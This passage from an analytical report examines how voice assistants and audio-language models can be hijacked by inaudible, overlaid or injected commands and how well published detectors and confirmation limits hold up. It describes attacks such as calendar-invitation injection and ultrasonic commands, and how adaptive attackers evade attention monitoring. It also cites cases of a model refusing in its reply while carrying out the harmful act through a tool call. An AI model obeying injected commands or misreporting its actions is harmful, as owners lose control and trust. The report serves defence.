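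In a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses the command, so L is close to the worst outcome the assistant allows. N also depends on L, since a larger reward attracts more attempts. Laboratory success rates measure a, and sometimes f, but cannot predict how many people will try.

### Several actions from one request

Google encourages customers to give Gemini for Home several requests at once. One hidden command can also start a sequence of actions, as it did on the Doubao phone.

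A sequence of actions can do more damage than a single action because later steps can use information from earlier ones. It is also less reliable. If each of five steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 59 per cent of the time, so an attacker would do better with a short sequence. For the owner, a sequence that stops halfway may be worse than one that finishes, for example if the assistant cancels a booking and then fails to make the new one.

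Agents such as Dots can carry out a sequence of actions over days. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its owner bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. A task that begins in a ChatGPT Voice conversation can also continue in text after the call ends. A misheard instruction could therefore have effects long after the sound has stopped. However, owners can see what a Dot is doing and monitoring, and Keverenge notes that they can remove tasks they no longer need.

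An owner may have trouble finding out how a strange task began. OpenAI warns that transcripts of voice conversations may not match what people said, particularly when they talk over one another or there is background noise. The company keeps the audio for 30 days.

### Access to private data

If an assistant can send email, an attacker does not need the hidden microphone that SurfingAttack required, because a single command can make the assistant find information and email it to the attacker, as in AudioHijack's calendar test.

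Assistants also hold more information that an attacker could find. Alexa+ has access to a customer's purchases, delivery address and preferred payment method, and customers can forward it emails from a child's school. Gemini for Home can summarise what the cameras recorded that day, and a burglar might use the summary to learn when the house is empty. Google lets household managers restrict searches of the camera history to people whose voices it recognises, or open them to guests and children.

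Research on text-based agents shows how the damage from an attack depends on the access people grant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let other browser extensions make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant did not check whether a click came from a person. The security company Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking. Voice assistants without liveness detection similarly do not check whether a command comes from a live speaker.

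### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Older assistants forgot most requests immediately after handling them. Alexa+ can store family recipes, dates and dietary preferences, and use them later to choose a restaurant or a recipe. A Dot learns its owner's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together.

A single sound that the assistant accepts can cause repeated harm if it creates a false memory. If the assistant uses that memory m times before anyone corrects it, and each use causes a loss of L, the total loss is m × L. Most such mistakes would be trivial, such as recording a guest's dislike of mushrooms in the owner's profile, but a wrong allergy or payment address could be serious. The owner may also struggle to trace the result to something the assistant overheard weeks earlier.

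Alexa+ keeps the context of a conversation when a customer moves from a speaker to a phone, car or computer, so something a kitchen speaker misheard could influence a later request typed at a desk. Attacks can plant false memories in text-based agents, but there appears to be no published test of how often a sound played in a room could do the same.

### Longer listening windows

An assistant that listens without requiring its wake word loses the filter that stops most overheard speech. Gemini for Home can keep the microphone active for a few seconds after each answer. According to Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*, once someone turns this feature on, everyone in the house can use it, including guests. Google says that on the older Google Assistant, people other than the main account holder needed an enrolled voice to use the feature. The company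 also says the new version is better at distinguishing commands from household chatter, but gives no error rate.

ChatGPT Voice can listen for much longer than a speaker that listens for eight extra seconds after each request. A subscriber on the $20 plan gets up to three hours in any 24-hour period, nearly 70 times the extra listening by such a speaker in a household that makes 20 requests a day, which totals less than three minutes. A ChatGPT Voice conversation can continue while the phone is locked or the person is using another app. OpenAI says the assistant may respond when people are talking to each other.

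The companies partly compensate by limiting what an assistant can do while it listens. During an open-ended chat with Gemini Live, Google's speakers cannot turn on the lights or create a calendar event. ChatGPT Voice can act through connected apps, but on phones and the web, the user has to give any approval it needs on the screen.

Wearable devices could also increase exposure by taking the assistant into places full of strangers. *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight while jogging. Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device that Meta has announced but not yet put on sale, requires a button press before it takes a request, which should prevent most accidental requests. It can also take notes in meetings. OpenAI is developing a similar function for Dots that could start follow-up tasks before the meeting ends. A participant could then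 try to start one of those tasks by indirect prompt injection.

### What hijacked assistants have reached

Two demonstrations against Google's Gemini show what an attacker can do once an assistant accepts a malicious instruction. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair placed instructions in calendar invitations, and Gemini followed them when the owner later asked about the calendar. In different versions of the attack, the assistant operated lights, shutters and a boiler, deleted calendar events, started a video stream and leaked information from emails. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

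The following year, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that attackers could also take over Gemini through Android notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and make it work for them.

Neither attack used sound, so they are not evidence that a loudspeaker could have done the same. They leave the value of a in the model unknown, but they show that f and L can be high, because a spoken instruction that got through would have the same effects wherever the assistant gives spoken and written requests the same tools. They also show that damage can spread from one product to another, since an entry in an online calendar changed the temperature of a real house.

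### Is voice worth an attacker's trouble?

An attacker who can send an invitation or a message has little reason to use sound. Text reaches the assistant exactly as written, costs almost nothing to send and can be sent from another country. Dots and Muse already work through inboxes and websites, so an attacker can reach the accounts that matter through text alone. Manufacturers that had to choose would protect more people from organised crime by fixing text injection first.

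However, a voice attack does not require the victim to click a link or the attacker to know the victim's address. Anyone in earshot of a device can attempt one, and a broadcast can reach thousands of devices at once, as a Burger King advertisement did. Visitors, neighbours and estranged partners are more likely than a distant criminal to be near the speaker and to want something from a particular household.

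Sound is also harder to mark as untrusted. When an assistant opens an email, it can record that the words came from outside, and its developer can forbid it to obey them. But it treats speech that follows a wake word as the owner's request. A perfect defence against instructions in emails and invitations would therefore do nothing to stop commands spoken by a television or a visitor.

Voice also differs from text in how often accidents happen. Emails hardly ever contain a valid command by chance, but the evidence in the Amazon lawsuit points to hundreds of millions of false wakes. Text is probably the greater danger when the attacker is a stranger who wants money, while voice matters more for attacks by people nearby and for accidents. Voice may also become more important, since OpenAI expects it to become the main way people use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's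 primary interface with new models* (2026). OpenAI is also reportedly planning a home speaker.

### How a more capable model could reduce the harm

A more capable assistant could also refuse more of the requests it shouldn't carry out. It might ask why its owner suddenly wants to email a whole calendar to a stranger, or recognise that "right" was part of a conversation about hardwood floors. A model with a record of what its owner usually buys could more easily spot an odd order. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation already stopped some of AudioHijack's attempts to email the calendar. Axios reports that OpenAI's new voice models pass spoken requests to its most advanced text models, so those requests may get better judgement than they used to.

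The model of harm gives a rough idea of how good that judgement would have to be. If new powers multiply f × L by g, a check must stop a share 1 − 1/g of unwanted actions to keep expected harm from rising. That share is 90 per cent for a tenfold increase and about 97 per cent for the thirtyfold increase in the earlier example. Samsung's experimental system caught 41 per cent of false wakes at its middle threshold, which would offset only about a 1.7-fold increase.

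OpenAI reports a much better result for ChatGPT Work, in which a second model reviews important actions before they run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, the system blocked every attempt to extract protected data in adversarial tests, including types of attack that the reviewing model had not seen in training. If a reviewer did as well on spoken commands, it could offset the added risk from almost any increase in an assistant's access to private data. But the result concerns data theft and may not hold for commands that make unwanted purchases or open doors.

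Checking requests for oddness also works only when the harmful request is odd, such as one to send a calendar to an unknown address. A request to turn off the heating, add an item to a weekly order or open the garage at six in the evening looks ordinary, so a model that judges only the words would not flag it, whoever spoke it.

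## Tests of defences that try to detect the attack

The transcript of a request to open the garage can look ordinary even if the request reached the assistant as ultrasound, inside altered music, or in a second voice underneath the owner's. Researchers have therefore built detectors that examine the sound, the voice or the model's internal calculations instead of the wording. Several scored well above 90 per cent in their inventors' own tests.

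### What counts as holding up

A high score in one laboratory is weak evidence that a defence would protect a household, because the inventors choose the test conditions. For a stronger case, other researchers need to have repeated the result, and the defence needs to work on devices that weren't used to develop it, since manufacturers keep releasing new ones. It also has to detect attacks adapted to evade it, and raise few enough false alarms that people leave it switched on.

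How low the false alarm rate should be is a matter of judgement. At a rate of 0.7 per cent, a household that makes 140 requests a week would lose about one a week, which seems a reasonable limit for a check that runs on every request.

Like a wake-word detector, most of these detectors give each sound a score and react if the score passes a threshold, so a threshold that catches more attacks also blocks more genuine requests. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of harmless sounds flagged. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless sound, which would be 50 per cent if the detector were guessing.

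### The trace that ultrasound leaves

When a microphone turns ultrasound into speech, it also produces something that ordinary speech mostly lacks. Let v be the spoken command. In the simplest form of the attack, the strength of the ultrasonic signal follows 1 + v, and the distortion in the microphone squares it:

(1 + v)² = 1 + 2v + v²

The constant is silent, 2v is the copy of the command that the assistant recognises, and v² is a by-product. A microphone also adds a squared by-product to ordinary speech, but it is tiny compared with the undistorted voice. In an attack, the distortion produces both the command and the by-product, so the by-product is much stronger relative to the command. The by-product makes the waveform lopsided because a square is never negative. It also adds energy at frequencies below the human voice, and this energy rises and falls with the loudness of the command.

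Roy and colleagues built a detector called LipRead on this principle in 2018, alongside their long-range attack. LipRead needs only a software change. According to Ning and colleagues, it analyses the sound's power, its correlation with itself over time and irregularities in its low frequencies.

Ning and colleagues also rebuilt LipRead and tested it on nine phones in a quiet laboratory, with 30 rounds on each. Its success rate was above 90 per cent on five of them (the iPhone 12, iPhone 13, iPhone 13 Pro Max, Samsung Galaxy S7 and Huawei nova 7 SE) and below 63.3 per cent on the other four (the iPhone 14 Pro, Redmi K50 Ultra, Pixel 2 and Pixel 3).

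Each phone was tested in only 30 rounds, but chance cannot explain the gap between the two groups of phones. The detector succeeded in more than 135 of 150 rounds on the first five phones and in fewer than 76 of 120 on the others. Brand did not predict success either, as the detector did well on the iPhone 13 but badly on the iPhone 14 Pro. Ning and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to differences between microphones, which is plausible because LipRead relies on a trace that the microphone creates.

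Ning and colleagues were presenting their own attack, so they had an interest in showing that existing defences fail. They describe the retest in a few sentences and give no false alarm rate. It is still valuable because outsiders rarely repeat tests of defences in this field. A product that used LipRead as Ning and colleagues rebuilt it would protect some customers well but others very little.

### Comparing several microphones

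A detector could avoid this problem by relying on how ultrasound travels instead of how one microphone distorts it. *EarArray*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, relies on ultrasound fading faster than speech and bending less easily around objects. Speech waves are long compared with a smart speaker, so they bend around it and reach all its microphones at similar strength. Ultrasonic waves are much shorter, so the speaker casts an acoustic shadow. In a simulation, almost no ultrasonic energy reached the side facing away from the source, while audible sound spread nearly evenly.

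Each microphone converts the ultrasound into speech, but the speech is louder at some microphones than at others. EarArray measures these differences and uses a simple trained classifier to decide whether a command arrived as ultrasound. It detected inaudible commands with 99 per cent accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89 per cent accuracy.

These results come from two microphone arrays that the researchers built, one with three microphones on a box shaped like a phone and one with five on a cylinder. EarArray needs at least three microphones, but the Google Home, one of the commercial speakers Zhang and colleagues list, has two. The other speakers on the list have six or seven, all on the top surface, whereas the researchers recommend placing them at different angles. Phones are better suited, since most have three or more microphones on different sides. But the phones'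 software generally did not let outside developers record from each microphone separately, so the manufacturer would have to install the detector. The results also apply only to ultrasound that travels through the air, not to attacks through a table.

Another reason not to rely on traces of distortion, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a sophisticated attacker can remove them. If they are right, LipRead could fail against an adaptive attacker even on the phones where it did well.

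### Learning what normal speech looks like

Another approach is to train a detector only on ordinary speech and have it flag anything that departs from it, so its designers don't need to collect examples of every attack on every device. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes such a detector, NormDetect. It compresses the pattern of frequencies in a recording, replaces the result with the closest patterns it has stored from normal speech, and rebuilds the recording from those. The rebuilt recording is fairly close to the original for normal speech but noticeably different for an attack, and the size of the difference is the detector's score.

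In a much broader test than EarArray's, with 383,320 samples from 24 devices, NormDetect had an average AUC of 99.48 per cent and an equal error rate of 2.23 per cent. Sources disagree somewhat about how well the method would transfer to a new device. Li and colleagues write that it does not rely on samples from specific devices, but a comparison by a rival detector's developers lists it as needing data from the device it protects.

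Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) present that rival in *MicGuard*. It also covers commands sent by laser and by electromagnetic interference. They trained it on 2,438 samples from a public collection of English speech and tested it on 16 phones, tablets, recorders and bare microphone sensors, none of which had supplied training data. The AUC averaged 98.8 per cent in a quiet office. It fell to 95.9 per cent with other people's speech playing at 70 decibels, partly because noise can make a genuine request look abnormal.

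In a separate comparison, MicGuard missed 0.6 per cent of attacks and wrongly rejected 0.9 per cent of genuine recordings, which would be a little more than one request a week in the example household. It took about a quarter of a second to run on a Huawei P40 phone, a noticeable but probably acceptable delay.

MicGuard has the best evidence on unseen devices of any ultrasound detector covered here, but Liu and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attacker. They predict that even an attacker with full knowledge of the system would fail, because using ultrasound to force a signal into a microphone always leaves disorder in the recording. Ning and colleagues' retest of LipRead gives reason to be cautious about such predictions, since the distortion LipRead looks for is also supposed to be unavoidable.

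### False alarms when attacks are rare

The practical effect of a 2.23 per cent equal error rate depends on how many attacks there are to catch. Suppose the example household installs a detector with that error rate. The household makes 140 genuine requests a week, or 7,280 a year, and someone attacks it once a year.

| Over one year | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests | 7,280 | about 162 |
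| Attacks | 1 | 0.98 |

The detector would almost certainly catch the attack, but only one alarm in about 166 would be real. The household would meanwhile lose three genuine requests a week. In general, if G is the number of genuine requests, A the number of attacks, f the false alarm rate and d the share of attacks detected, then

share of alarms that are real = A × d ÷ (A × d + G × f)

One attack a year is a generous assumption, given that there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an inaudible command. If one home in a thousand suffered one attack a year, there would be about 166,000 false alarms for every real one. After repeated false alarms, an owner would probably ignore the detector or switch it off, and would then be unprotected against a real attack.

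A manufacturer could set a stricter threshold for raising the alarm, but the detector would then miss more attacks. It could also run the detector only on requests that could do serious harm. If a user makes two requests a week that involve money or private messages, a false alarm rate of 2.23 per cent means one false alarm about every 22 weeks, which few people would mind.

The error rate also varies between homes, which the average does not show. Noise and unusual microphones raise it, so a family with a loud kitchen might have most of its requests blocked at dinner time and none at night.

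Combining detectors increases false alarms, because each one adds its own. If two independent checks each block 2 per cent of genuine requests, together they block almost 4 per cent.

### Blocking the command instead of detecting it

The SUAD team (Liu and colleagues), which sent commands through tables, points out that detection can also come too late, because an assistant may carry out a command before the owner sees a warning. Shutting off the microphone would stop the attack but also stop the owner from using the assistant. The team's alternative, SUAD Defense, has the phone's loudspeaker constantly play a faint signal that disrupts inaudible commands.

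The blocking signal is very high-pitched. When the microphone picks up only this signal and ordinary speech, the signal adds a little high-pitched noise that hardly affects speech recognition. An ultrasonic attack includes a strong tone that interacts with the command in the microphone to produce audible speech. The tone also interacts with the blocking signal, turning it into interference at speech frequencies, so the speech recogniser cannot make out the words.

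Liu and colleagues designed the signal so that the recogniser would get more than 70 per cent of the characters wrong. Since a phone cannot predict an attack's start time or frequency, they varied both during training.

They then tested the defence against SurfingAttack, DolphinAttack and their own attack through a table, all at 50 centimetres. It blocked more than 98 per cent of each. The rate stayed above 98 per cent when they varied the attack's frequency, and changed little when they varied its timing. Ordinary wake words, played 100 times, still worked during the attacks.

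This is the best result for any ultrasound defence that leaves the assistant usable, but only the inventors have reported it. They kept adjusting the signal until it defeated every sample in their simulated test set, so that set could no longer show how well the signal would work on new commands. The trials on phones tested the wake word, not commands to an assistant that was already listening. Even with a perfect score in 100 plays of ordinary speech, the true failure rate could be up to about 3 per cent. The team varied the attack's timing at random but did not test an attacker who knows about the blocking signal.

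A signal that plays all day also has to be harmless. The EarArray team objects to defences that constantly emit ultrasound, citing reports of headaches, nausea and hearing loss in people, and the effect on pets. They were criticising separate ultrasonic equipment, and a phone's faint signal may be less of a problem. But Liu and colleagues chose a pitch near the upper limit of human hearing so that a phone could play it, and they did not test the defence on any listeners, including children or dogs.

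### Warning a model and asking it to check itself

These ultrasound defences would not help against an altered recording that a user gives to an audio-language model, because nothing unusual happens in a microphone. Chen and colleagues found no defence designed for their attack, AudioHijack, so they adapted several from research on text and speech recognition.

The simplest defence was to warn the model about prompt injection and show it examples of normal and manipulated exchanges. For most kinds of misbehaviour, including tool misuse, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points. The rate fell further only for attacks that made the model refuse the user's request or produce phishing links. The defence mostly failed even though the test was an easy one, in which the attacker had prepared the recordings for a model without the warning.

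Liu and colleagues, who laid speech over the user's own, separately tested two kinds of protective instruction on Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The instructions made the attacks somewhat less successful, but helped less than a defence that processed the sound first. Two teams using different attacks and different models have now found that warnings are not enough. This is probably because a warning has to outweigh sound that the attacker has made as influential as possible.

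Chen and colleagues also had the model compare its answer with the user's original request and report any mismatch. This check caught 28 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of harmless recordings. In the example household, that would mean five or six false alarms a week.

The self-check worked better on openly malicious answers than on less obvious sabotage. If an attack makes the model refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, the answer still looks like a response to the user, so it gives little sign of an attack. The result is somewhat more encouraging for tool use than the average, because an email to a stranger is a more obvious mismatch with the user's request than a refusal is. But the self-check still depends on the judgement of a model that the attacker has already influenced.

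### Disturbing the sound and watching the model's attention

A small disturbance can break the effect of some altered sounds while leaving ordinary speech intelligible. A detector can exploit this by running the model on the recording twice, once as it arrived and once slightly distorted, and measuring how much the output changes.

Chen and colleagues tried two versions. The first hid some of the audio tokens from the model, and its AUC ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, with equal error rates of 21 to 36 per cent. Even at the lowest error rate, the detector would wrongly flag about one harmless recording in five. The second distorted the sound itself, by methods such as filtering and resampling. All four variants of it had an AUC below 60 per cent, not much better than guessing.

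The distortion checks came from WaveGuard, a defence for speech recognisers that compares two transcripts. An audio-language model can reasonably word its answer in many ways, so Chen and colleagues had to compare the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens instead. This change may explain part of the failure. The result shows that a developer cannot simply move WaveGuard to a new kind of model, but it does not show that WaveGuard fails on speech recognisers.

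Monitoring the model's attention worked much better. The attack succeeds by shifting the model's attention weights from the user's request to the recording. Chen and colleagues measured the difference in attention between the two throughout the model and trained a simple classifier on the results. Of the recordings it flagged, 98 per cent were attacks (a precision of 0.98), and it caught 93 per cent of attacks (a recall of 0.93).

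Chen and colleagues then tested the monitoring against an adaptive attacker who knew about it. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the share of attacks that escaped detection rose from 7 to 31 per cent. Adapting lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 0.10. A stronger attack is easier to detect, as Chen and colleagues point out, but on these figures the attacker gains more from adapting than they lose in success rate.

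Precision is also a misleading guide to everyday use. If half of the recordings in a test are attacks, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 imply false alarms on about 1.9 per cent of harmless recordings. The adaptive attacker's figures imply about 7.7 per cent. In ordinary use nearly all recordings are harmless, so most of the same detector's warnings would be false.

Monitoring attention also requires access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a developer who rents one through a programming interface usually does not. Still, this experiment is more informative than most in the field, because the researchers attacked their own best defence and published the lower figure that resulted.

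### Separating two voices

If an attacker speaks over the owner, a defence could separate the voices before the model receives them. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments with overlaid speech, built a system that splits the recording into a dominant voice and whatever remains. It compares the two tracks to estimate whether they come from the same speaker, then transcribes the weaker one to distinguish meaningful words from a cough or laughter. It blocks the request only if the weaker track is loud enough, appears to come from someone else and contains meaningful speech. The system doesn't require anyone to enrol a voice beforehand.

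The defence reduced the attack success rate for all ten disguises, and the average fell from 49 to about 14 per cent. The rate fell from 81.55 to 33.95 per cent for the disguise that imitated an ultrasonic command, from 70.55 to 2.32 per cent for the other inaudible disguise, and from 72.36 to 29 per cent for speech in a foreign language.

That is a large improvement, but a third of the ultrasonic-style commands still got through. Liu and colleagues describe their system as especially good at detecting such commands, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

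The system's false alarm rate depended heavily on background noise. The researchers mixed 200 harmless requests with recorded noise from each of six places. The system wrongly blocked none of the requests with station noise, one with street traffic, two with bus noise and three with park noise. It wrongly blocked 28 (14 per cent) with cafeteria noise and 70 (35 per cent) with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking.

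The system makes these mistakes because a colleague's conversation is much like an injected command. In both cases, a second voice is saying meaningful words while the owner speaks. A living room with a television on is probably more like the meeting room than the park, but the published results do not include a home. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask for confirmation when it is unsure, but acknowledge that this would burden users.

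The defence also relies on the owner speaking at the same time as the attacker, because otherwise there is only one voice and nothing to compare it with. The defence can be less reliable if the attacker uses a recording or a clone of the owner's voice, because the two tracks then appear to come from one person. The team left tests of such attackers to future work.

### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares each request with a voice the assistant already knows. During enrolment, the software turns several recordings of the owner into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about the voice. It converts each new request in the same way and calculates how similar the two embeddings are. If e is the enrolled voice, x the new recording and s(e, x) their similarity, the system accepts the speaker when

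s(e, x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold the manufacturer picks. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, for instance when the owner has a cold or is calling from another room.

Such a check could stop a visitor, a child or a television from giving commands, but it was never a strong barrier against someone with a recording of the owner. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) traces the first documented attack to the 1990s, when researchers got past early systems by replaying a recorded voice.

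Voice cloning has made the attacker's task easier still, because the attacker is no longer limited to replaying what the owner once said. According to Kamel and colleagues, attackers used to need hours of recordings to imitate someone and now need seconds. They don't need to know anything about the verification system, and cloned voices routinely fool both software and people. The SUAD team sent commands in cloned voices through tables, and six phones accepted them.

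Kamel and colleagues also cite large frauds as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication are no longer theoretical. In one 2024 case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with imitations of several executives. But these frauds fooled employees, not speaker-verification software, so they show how convincing imitations have become but not how often an assistant would accept one.

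An attacker can also alter a recording of a different person so that the software takes it for the owner. Wang, Lei and colleagues tested this in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), using eight verification models, three playback devices and three recording devices. Their attacks succeeded at least 33.5 per cent of the time over the air. Kamel and colleagues consider such attacks less mature than voice cloning because they often fail after the sound crosses a room. An attacker who can clone the owner's voice has little reason to use them.

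The altered recordings were difficult to detect. Wang and colleagues' detector, trained only on genuine speech, had an equal error rate of 11.2 per cent on their collection of 628,000 samples. This was 8.6 percentage points lower than the method they compared it with, but the detector would still wrongly reject about 16 of the example household's 140 weekly requests. Wang and colleagues also report that earlier detectors performed considerably worse on unfamiliar data, often because their designers had assumed that the attacker would target exactly the model used for detection.

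Developers have also begun to use audio-language models for speaker verification, asking the model whether two recordings come from the same person. Early versions did worse than specialised software, but after further training some have matched or beaten it on short recordings. Kamel and colleagues warn that this exposes the check to prompt injection, since a recording could contain instructions that influence the model's answer.

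### Checking that someone is there

A cloned voice normally has to come out of a loudspeaker. Liveness detection looks for signs of that, such as the way a loudspeaker changes the balance of frequencies in a voice. Some systems use only the recorded sound, while others need several microphones, a motion sensor or radar.

*Void*, a liveness detector that uses only sound, performed very differently on two datasets. Its equal error rate was 0.3 per cent on its developers' own collection of 255,173 samples from 120 people, but 11.6 per cent on 18,030 public samples from 42 people, recorded with a wider range of devices. In the example household, the first rate would mean one wrongly blocked request every two or three weeks, and the second about 16 every week.

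The higher figure is the better guide to performance in a new product, because other people made those recordings, in conditions the developers did not control. Adding a second method to *Void* reduced the error rate on the public collection to 8.7 per cent. A slower, much larger system reached 7.4 per cent, which would still block ten genuine requests a week.

Using liveness detection and speaker verification together makes sense because they could stop different attacks. A liveness check could stop a television, an advertisement or a cloned voice, but not a visitor who speaks to the device. Speaker verification could stop the visitor but may accept the cloned voice. Together, though, they would raise more false alarms than either would alone. A strict liveness check would also reject genuine requests from people who speak through a communication aid, because those requests come from a loudspeaker.

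Kamel and colleagues conclude that existing checks against fake voices mostly react to known attacks and that adaptive attackers can bypass them. A matching voice is therefore useful evidence of who is speaking to an assistant, but a poor substitute for permission to move money or open a door.

### The defences compared

No defence has passed all four tests. MicGuard comes closest among the ultrasound detectors, but it cannot stop audible commands, and only its inventors are known to have tested it. SUAD's blocking signal has the most impressive result against inaudible commands but almost no independent support. Attention monitoring stands out among the defences against altered recordings because it caught 93 per cent of attacks with few false alarms (about 2 per cent if half the test clips were attacks), but it missed nearly a third of attacks once the attacker adapted.

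In the table, a dash means "not shown", not "failed". For defences that work on a language model, the third column refers to models instead of devices.

| Defence | Repeated by others? | Works on unseen devices? | Survives an adaptive attacker? | Tolerable false alarm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipRead | Only in part | No, below 63.3% success on four of nine phones | Doubtful | – |
| EarArray | – | –, two purpose-built arrays | – | –, 99% overall accuracy |
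| NormDetect | – | Promising on 24 devices, but disputed | – | No, 2.23% |
| MicGuard | – | Yes, 16 devices | Argued but not tested | Nearly, 0.9% |
| SUAD's blocking signal | – | – | – | Possibly, no interference in a small test |
| Warnings in the prompt | Two teams found them weak | Weak on two models | No, weak even without one | – |
| Self-checking | – | – | No, caught 28% even without one | No, 4% |
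| Hiding audio tokens | – | – | – | No, 21 to 36% |
| Distorting the sound | – | – | No, close to guessing even without one | No |
| Attention monitoring | – | – | In part, recall fell from 0.93 to 0.69 | Probably not, about 2% if half the test clips were attacks |
| Voice separation | – | – | Not tested; weaker against cloned voices | Only away from other talkers, 0 to 35% |
| Speaker verification | Many teams have broken it | Varies | No, voice cloning defeats it | Depends on the threshold |
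| Wang and colleagues' detector | – | – | – | No, 11.2% |
| *Void* | – | Much weaker on public recordings | Doubtful | No, 11.6% on public recordings |

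## Evidence on limits to what a voice request can do

Since no detector catches every attack, an assistant needs limits that still work after it has accepted a bad request. A manufacturer can make it ask for confirmation or a PIN, require approval on an unlocked phone, cap spending, or leave a function out. In the model of harm H = N × a × f × L, confirmation reduces f, the chance that an unwanted action follows, and a spending cap reduces L, the loss when one does. None of these limits changes N × a, the number of unwanted sounds the assistant accepts.

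With a $50 daily spending cap, an attacker can spend no more than that each day, even if every other defense fails. But the cap doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as emailing the owner's calendar to a stranger, so messages, private data and door locks need some other limit.

### Answering by voice or on another device

A spoken confirmation uses the same channel as the bad request, and in the Portland case the assistant mistook background talk for a confirmation. A deliberate attacker is more likely to succeed, because anyone who can play a request can usually play an answer too.

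If an assistant asks for confirmation before acting, an attacker's request succeeds with probability p × q, where p is the probability that the assistant accepts the request and q is the probability that its question then gets a yes. When the attacker can also play the answer, q may be about as high as p. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each step would then get past both 81 per cent of the time, if the two steps are independent. When the owner has to approve the action on a phone, q depends on how often owners approve things they did not ask for.

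A spoken code protects well against accidents. Background talk often contains a "yes" but hardly ever the right four digits, and a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A television advertisement cannot contain the code for every home. But the owner has to say the code aloud, so a visitor or child can overhear it, or a hidden recorder can capture it. Anyone who has the code can then supply it as easily as a "yes".

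Requiring an unlocked phone helps most when nobody is using the phone. It helps much less during a conversation with the assistant, because the owner has probably unlocked the phone already. The volunteers in the Doubao test, for example, were using the phone when it carried out inaudible commands. An approval request on the screen could still have stopped those commands if it named the recipient or the amount. Without those details, an owner who had just asked for something else might think the approval was for their own request.

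### What the makers require

Amazon allows voice purchases by default. Customers can turn off voice purchasing or add a confirmation code, which Amazon says Alexa will ask them to say out loud. The table also includes other makers' rules from earlier sections. A dash means "not confirmed".

| Action | Limit | Applies by default? | Can a voice in the room satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa: buying from Amazon | Spoken code | No | Yes |
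| Alexa: buying from Amazon through a children's skill | Customer's approval for each purchase | Yes | – |
| Alexa+: paying through an add-on | Explicit confirmation | Yes, Amazon requires it of developers | Probably, on a speaker without a screen |
| Alexa+: sending email | Customer must first link an account | Yes | No, the setting is in the app |
| Alexa: calling the emergency services | Customer must first set up a feature that allows it | Yes | – |
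| ChatGPT Voice: actions that need approval, on phones and the web | Approval on the screen | Yes | No |
| Dots: paying at a checkout | Owner's approval | Yes | – |
| Gemini Live on Google's speakers: lights and calendar events | Not available during an open-ended chat | Yes | No |

The limits on email and emergency calls are one-time permissions. Once a customer has linked an email account, the link doesn't distinguish the customer's later requests from anyone else's. Requiring permission does protect people who never wanted the feature, which is a good reason to leave powerful functions off until someone asks for them.

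Amazon's purchase settings may not apply when a customer has given payment details directly to a skill's developer. Amazon will refund an accidental purchase of digital content if the customer asks within seven days, but refunds for food ordered through a restaurant's skill depend on the restaurant's policy.

Amazon's parental controls show why a limit should not depend on recognising a voice. If a parent turns on Amazon Kids for a speaker, nobody can use that speaker to buy from Amazon by voice, and calls and messages can reach only the household, contacts the parent has chosen and any emergency numbers the parent has enabled. A parent can instead create a voice ID for the child, so that the restrictions apply when the child uses different speakers. But Amazon warns that Alexa does not apply the parental controls when it does not recognise the child's voice. A cold or a noisy room could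 therefore remove the restrictions. It would be safer to apply them to every voice Alexa does not recognise.

### A model that asks first

AudioHijack's calendar test provides a little direct evidence on the effect of asking users for confirmation. The attack succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email, compared with 83 per cent on Phi-4-Multimodal and 95 per cent on Ultravox. Asking probably explains most of the gap, because Voxtral-Mini scored 89 per cent on Chen and colleagues' separate measure of whether the injection itself had worked, slightly more than Phi-4-Multimodal's 85.

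The result does not show how well confirmation would protect a real user. The three models differ in many other ways, and a trial apparently counted as a failed attack as soon as the model asked for confirmation, even though some users would have said yes.

Voxtral-Mini was also inconsistent about asking permission. It downloaded a file from an attacker-controlled source in at least 89 per cent of trials, although a malicious file can do as much damage as a stolen calendar. It had been given no rule about which actions needed permission and had only learned a tendency to ask about some of them.

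A rule that separate software enforces is stronger than a model's habit of asking for approval, because an attacker cannot persuade the software to skip that step. If the model proposes an email, the software holds it until the owner approves it, whatever sound led the model to propose it. If approval depends on habit, the same model chooses the action and decides whether to ask, so an attacker who controls the model may control both decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues for this reason that protection should come from software that checks each action, not from the model's ability to notice an attack.

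A model's reply can also differ from its actions. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of voice agents by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), cites cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its reply but carried it out through a tool call. A tester who read only the replies would count those cases as safe.

### How much inconvenience owners accept
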